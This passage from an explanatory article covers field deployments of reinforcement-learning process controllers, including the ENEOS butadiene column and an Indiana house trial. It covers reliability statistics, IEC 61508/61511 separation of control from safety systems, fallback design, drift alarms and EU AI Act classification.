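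The first long test of full control ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022. For 35 days, no operator had to take over and the column made no off-specification product. Operators would normally have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. Yokogawa reported that rain and snow caused sharp changes in outdoor temperature during the test, which can disturb the column.

The agent then stayed in control for most of a year, and ENEOS Materials officially adopted it in March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023). During that year it handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and daily changes in the feed. Control Global reports that steam use was about 40% lower than under manual control. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said that the agent had since worked through regular shutdowns and maintenance without model-related problems. Yokogawa's *"A world's first"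 is now routine* describes it as still in use.

The 40% reduction is harder to interpret than the clean record. It refers to the year after the 35-day test, and Control Global does not explain how the companies allowed for differences in weather, feed or production. Those differences could explain part of a reduction this large, but are unlikely to explain all of it. The chiller trials had a much stronger design because they alternated controllers daily. The baseline for the 40% was also a person making an adjustment every 15 minutes, so a plant with a good automatic controller should expect a smaller reduction. The published figures come from the two companies and were not independently measured.

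### From one column to a standard product

Yokogawa has since added AI control and AI estimation functions to CENTUM, its main control system for plants. Its release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that they would be standard in version R7.02, on sale from 19 November 2026.

*L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (Le Fil IA, 2026) identifies Yokogawa's AI control as reinforcement learning with FKDPP, the algorithm used at Yokkaichi. It reports that an "AI control block" runs in the same controller as the ordinary loops, and that operators monitor it from their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. The agent still trains in a simulator, and the plant owner evaluates it before it goes live. These details need checking, because Le Fil IA is a French news site whose articles are written by AI agents and published without prior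 human review.

According to Le Fil IA, Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975. With a standard function, their owners don't need a separate integration project, but they still need a simulator of each process that is good enough to train on. The site also reports preliminary results from Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia where several coordinated agents run the unit that removes acid gases. The unit used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity.

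### What 840 clean hours prove

Suppose failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance, so e^(−λT) = 0.05 and

λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

For the 840-hour test, the limit is 3/840, or about 0.0036 failures per hour, which is one failure every 280 hours (about 12 days). An agent that failed this often would still complete such a test without a failure one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower, but the test alone can't show that.

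IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sets much lower limits. It defines four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4) and gives each a range of dangerous failure rates for a safety function that works continuously. The table uses the highest rate allowed at the first three levels.

| Failure rate per hour | Failure-free operation needed to support it | Example |
|---|---|---|
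| 0.0036 | 35 days | the 2022 test |
| 0.000086 | 4 years | routine use at Yokkaichi, if it had no failures |
| 0.00001 | 34 years | SIL 1 |
| 0.000001 | 340 years | SIL 2 |
| 0.0000001 | 3,400 years | SIL 3 |

The 35-day test is too short for the least demanding level by a factor of about 360, and four clean years are too short by a factor of nearly nine. The ENEOS agent is not a safety function and need not meet these limits, but nobody could justify replacing an interlock with such an agent based on its operating record. Manufacturers of safety equipment avoid a 34-year wait by combining failure data for individual components with redundancy and strict design procedures, but a trained neural network has no comparable component data.

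The calculation also depends on assumptions that a learned policy can easily break. A fixed policy tends to repeat the same mistake in the same situation, so its failure rate changes with conditions. The 2022 test took place in winter, so it could not have revealed a fault that appears only on hot days. The following year of operation is useful as evidence mainly because it included a summer.

The agent must also stay the same. Retraining restarts the count unless engineers can show that the new version behaves like the old one. An agent that updates every night, like the one on the algae pond, runs each version for only 24 hours, which supports a limit no lower than 0.125 failures per hour. Pooling 34 plants could supply 34 years of operation in one year, but only if their agents and processes were practically interchangeable.

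Someone has to define a failure beforehand and be able to detect it. ENEOS counted manual takeovers and off-specification product, which are not necessarily dangerous. Slow damage to a pump might not appear in either count.

### A harder month in an Indiana house

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) report a less smooth handover. They tested a learning agent and a model predictive controller in an occupied 1920s house with a heat pump and electric backup heating. The earlier field tests of reinforcement learning in homes that they knew of totaled only 43 days.

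The team first trained the agent to imitate the old controller, using 29 days of records from the heat pump's own control system. Training fitted a simple thermal model of the house and the weights of a cost formula so that the agent's planned heating matched the recorded heating. In operation, the agent planned 24 hours ahead, sent the thermostat a new setpoint every hour, and normally updated its model and weights at midnight.

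| | Constant setpoint | Predictive control | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for the indoor–outdoor difference | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The learning agent's 20.9% saving has a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 38.4%, but the difference between the two controllers is not statistically significant after either adjustment. Well over half of the saving seems to have come from keeping the house cooler. The occupants' preferred temperature averaged 19.5 °C. The two controllers also ran in different winters, early 2023 and early 2025, so changes in the household could have affected the comparison.

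The agent first imitated the old controller so that it would start safely, but the house became cold and an occupant complained on the second day. Imitation had left the weight on temperature close to zero, probably because the old controller had kept the setpoint mostly constant and the records contained few large deviations from which to infer how much temperature mattered. The weight rose quickly on the first day, when the agent updated every two hours. The occupants complained twice more in mid-February, both times at 18 °C, although that matched their stated preference for those hours.

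Failures in communication or measurement interrupted the agent five times, or roughly once for every five days of running. About seven days of operation were lost, and each failure took between half a day and two days of work to fix. Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison in a commercial building where controller failures also often came from problems such as communication errors rather than from the algorithms. A plant's wired signals are probably more dependable than those of an internet-connected thermostat, but a reliability figure for the policy alone would still leave out a major source of failures.

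A lost command can do lasting harm to an agent that learns live. If the log records the command as applied, the agent trains on a false transition, as it would with the rows logged while the tank's cut-out overruled the relay. A controller with a fixed model loses only that one action. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before training on the transition.

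They estimate that their agent would be faster to install in another house, taking six engineer-days compared with nine for predictive control. However, one engineer-day could cost more than $1,000, which is what a typical home would save on energy over several years.

### Keeping protection separate from control

IEC 61511 applies the principles of IEC 61508 to the process industries. It distinguishes the basic process control system, which runs the plant, from the safety instrumented system, which brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is reached. Unless the control system meets the standard's safety requirements, the two must be independent enough that a control failure can't compromise the safety system. A learning agent belongs on the control side, even when it runs inside the plant's main controller.

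To be independent of the agent, a safety system must have its own sensors. If the tank's agent and its thermal cut-out share a thermometer that sticks at 60 °C, the agent may keep heating and the cut-out will never trip, even if the two run on separate software.

Even an independent interlock protects less well if the agent often relies on it, as with the tank's cut-out. IEC 61511 treats a safety function as low-demand if the plant needs it no more than once a year. By the 3/T rule, an engineer needs three years without a demand to be 95% confident that an agent stays within that rate. The 35-day test alone can't rule out a rate as high as 31 demands a year. At that rate, an interlock that fails once in a hundred demands could lead to an accident about every three years.

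Four years with "no model-related problems" at Yokkaichi would meet the once-a-year criterion, provided that the phrase means the agent never triggered an interlock. Even with a much longer record, an engineer following IEC 61511 may not assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

### Limits and fallback

Interlocks should rarely have to act, so engineers set tighter limits on the value of each command and how fast it may change. These limits belong in the plant's controller, outside the learned policy and after any step that adds exploration noise. In the Indiana house, a fixed rule blocked any setpoint below 17 °C. It guarded against a dangerously cold house but not against discomfort, since two of the complaints came at 18 °C.

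Limiting each command separately can still allow a dangerous combination. A boiler's lowest permitted air supply may be safe at low load, and its highest permitted fuel feed may be safe with plenty of air, but together they produce carbon monoxide. Boiler controls therefore often prevent fuel from increasing until the air has, and an agent needs the same restriction.

The legacy controller also has to detect when the agent stops working. In a common arrangement, the agent must send a signal, called a heartbeat, at every step. If the heartbeat stops or a key sensor fails, the legacy controller takes over.

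This fallback can disturb the plant. Suppose an agent holds a steam valve at 40% and the temperature half a degree below its setpoint, while a PI controller runs in the background with a gain of 4% of valve opening per degree and an integral time of 20 minutes. The controller can't move the valve, but it keeps adding up the error, so its command rises by 4 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.1% a minute. If the command began at 40%, it would rise by 48 percentage points in eight hours, and the controller would open the valve to 88% when it took over.

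To prevent this, the PI controller has to track the command that the valve actually receives. At every step, the software sets the integral part to

I = u_applied − K · e

Here that is 40 − 4 × 0.5 = 38%. If the agent fails, the PI controller's first command is 38 + 2 = 40%, and the command then moves by 0.1% a minute while the error stays at half a degree. Engineers call this kind of handover bumpless transfer. A relay has no accumulated error, but it needs the heater's last position.

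Even after a smooth transfer, the legacy controller may struggle because the agent may have taken the plant to conditions that the old controller never had to handle, such as the tank at 68 °C with a hot element. Engineers can test this in a simulator by handing control back from many states. If the fallback is a person, as at Yokkaichi, that person needs practice. After four years of automatic control, some operators may rarely have adjusted those two valves, so planned periods of manual operation would be a sensible precaution.

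### Drift alarms and withdrawal

A policy can stay within every limit while the plant slowly changes. A drift alarm can detect such changes by comparing the plant's behaviour with predictions from the agent's model or a simple separate one. Suppose part of the tank's heater fails, and a minute of heating raises the temperature by 0.09 °C instead of 0.12 °C. If individual readings scatter by 0.05 °C, the fault can't be detected from one row. But the average over the 33 heating minutes in a normal cycle has a standard error of about 0.009 °C if the scatter is independent, so a fall of 0.03 °C in that average stands out.

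Engineers can set alarms on the agent's learned values too. In the Indiana house, the learned value for the effective area through which sunshine warmed the rooms drifted below zero, which implied that the sun cooled the house. An alarm for negative values would have caught the error. Mulayim and colleagues think it may have arisen because the agent did not explore and because the heating it planned often differed from what the heat pump delivered. The agent still saved energy, so such an alarm should prompt an investigation, but not necessarily a shutdown.

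It is best to agree on the criteria for withdrawing an agent before it starts, because people who have spent months on a project may find reasons to continue. These can include the number of interlock trips, the hours spent in fallback and the cost compared with recent periods under the old controller. Comfort or product quality needs its own threshold, because it can decline while costs fall. Practitioners often accept up to 10% of people being dissatisfied with the temperature. By that standard, the house's learning agent would have failed at 13.5%, while predictive control would have passed at 9.9%.

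### Correcting an action before it reaches the plant

Fixed limits can block a bad action but don't suggest a better one. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, tested a method that adjusts each action just before the plant receives it. They used a simulated polymer reactor with three tasks: starting up, and changing the product grade in either direction. The training data came from PI controllers with random tuning, as in their work on HOFLON. The method works as follows:

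1. Train a network on the log to predict the cost of an action in a given state. The cost is the error in polymer concentration plus the error in temperature.
2. Restrict the network so that the predicted cost is convex in the action, which means that its graph is bowl-shaped. This requires non-negative weights along the action's path through the network, and activation functions that are convex and never decrease. The cost can depend on the state in any way.
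3. During operation, take the policy's proposed action a and move it a small step down the slope: a ← a − η · ∂c/∂a, where c is the predicted cost and η is the step size.
4. Bring the result within the permitted range and apply it.

For example, if the predicted cost is (a − 2)² and the policy proposes a = 5, the slope is 6. With η = 0.1, the corrected action is 5 − 0.1 × 6 = 4.4. An ordinary network's cost curve may have several dips, so following its slope can lead away from the best action, but a bowl-shaped curve has only one dip.

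The restricted network predicted cost less accurately than an ordinary network, with an average error of 2.20 compared with 0.47, but corrections based on it controlled the reactor better. The two networks often led to opposite corrections to the coolant temperature. Durkin and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network's predictions depended mainly on the state and little on the action, much like the chiller models whose predictions did not depend on the settings they were meant to evaluate.

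The table gives average scores on a scale where the worst PI run scores 0 and the best scores 100.

| Control | Start-up | Grade change down | Grade change up |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI controllers | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Imitation | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Imitation, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| IQL | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| IQL, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

Correction greatly improved the weak imitation policy but made little difference to implicit Q-learning (IQL), which was already good. It did raise IQL's worst start-up score from 72.7 to 81.1, and the worst run on a plant may matter more than the average.

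The method is less of a safety measure than its title suggests, because its cost function measures distance from the target, not from the temperature of about 365 K where the reaction runs away. On the upward grade change, the corrected imitation policy reached its target faster but overshot more at first, and the step size needed careful tuning. An engineer could add limit violations to the cost function, but a log of safe operation contains no violations to learn from.

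Convexity doesn't solve the problem of narrow data either. In the one-variable plant, all three models that fit the old log predict a next deviation of size |ax + bu|, which is convex in u for any values of a and b. A correction that minimizes the deviation predicted by the "heating cools" model would still move u in the wrong direction.

### Guidance and law

In December 2025, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, with several partner agencies, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The voluntary guidance recommends that owners understand the risks of AI, consider whether each use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. The staged handover at Yokkaichi began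 years earlier but fits this advice well.

Annex III of the European Union's binding AI Act lists high-risk uses, including AI systems that serve as safety components in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include chemical plants or refineries, as Le Fil IA points out. A European version of the butadiene column would therefore fall outside this category, although EU law on major accident hazards can still apply.

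For the sectors on the list, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on whether it counts as a safety component. According to Le Fil IA, amendments adopted on 8 July 2026 exclude systems that only optimise, automate or control quality, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that trims fan speeds in a district heating plant would probably be excluded if independent interlocks made its failures harmless, but it might count as high-risk if there were no other safeguard to prevent its mistakes from injuring someone. According to the site, the classification will probably depend on each plant's risk analysis. It reports that the high-risk requirements apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate from 2 August 2028.
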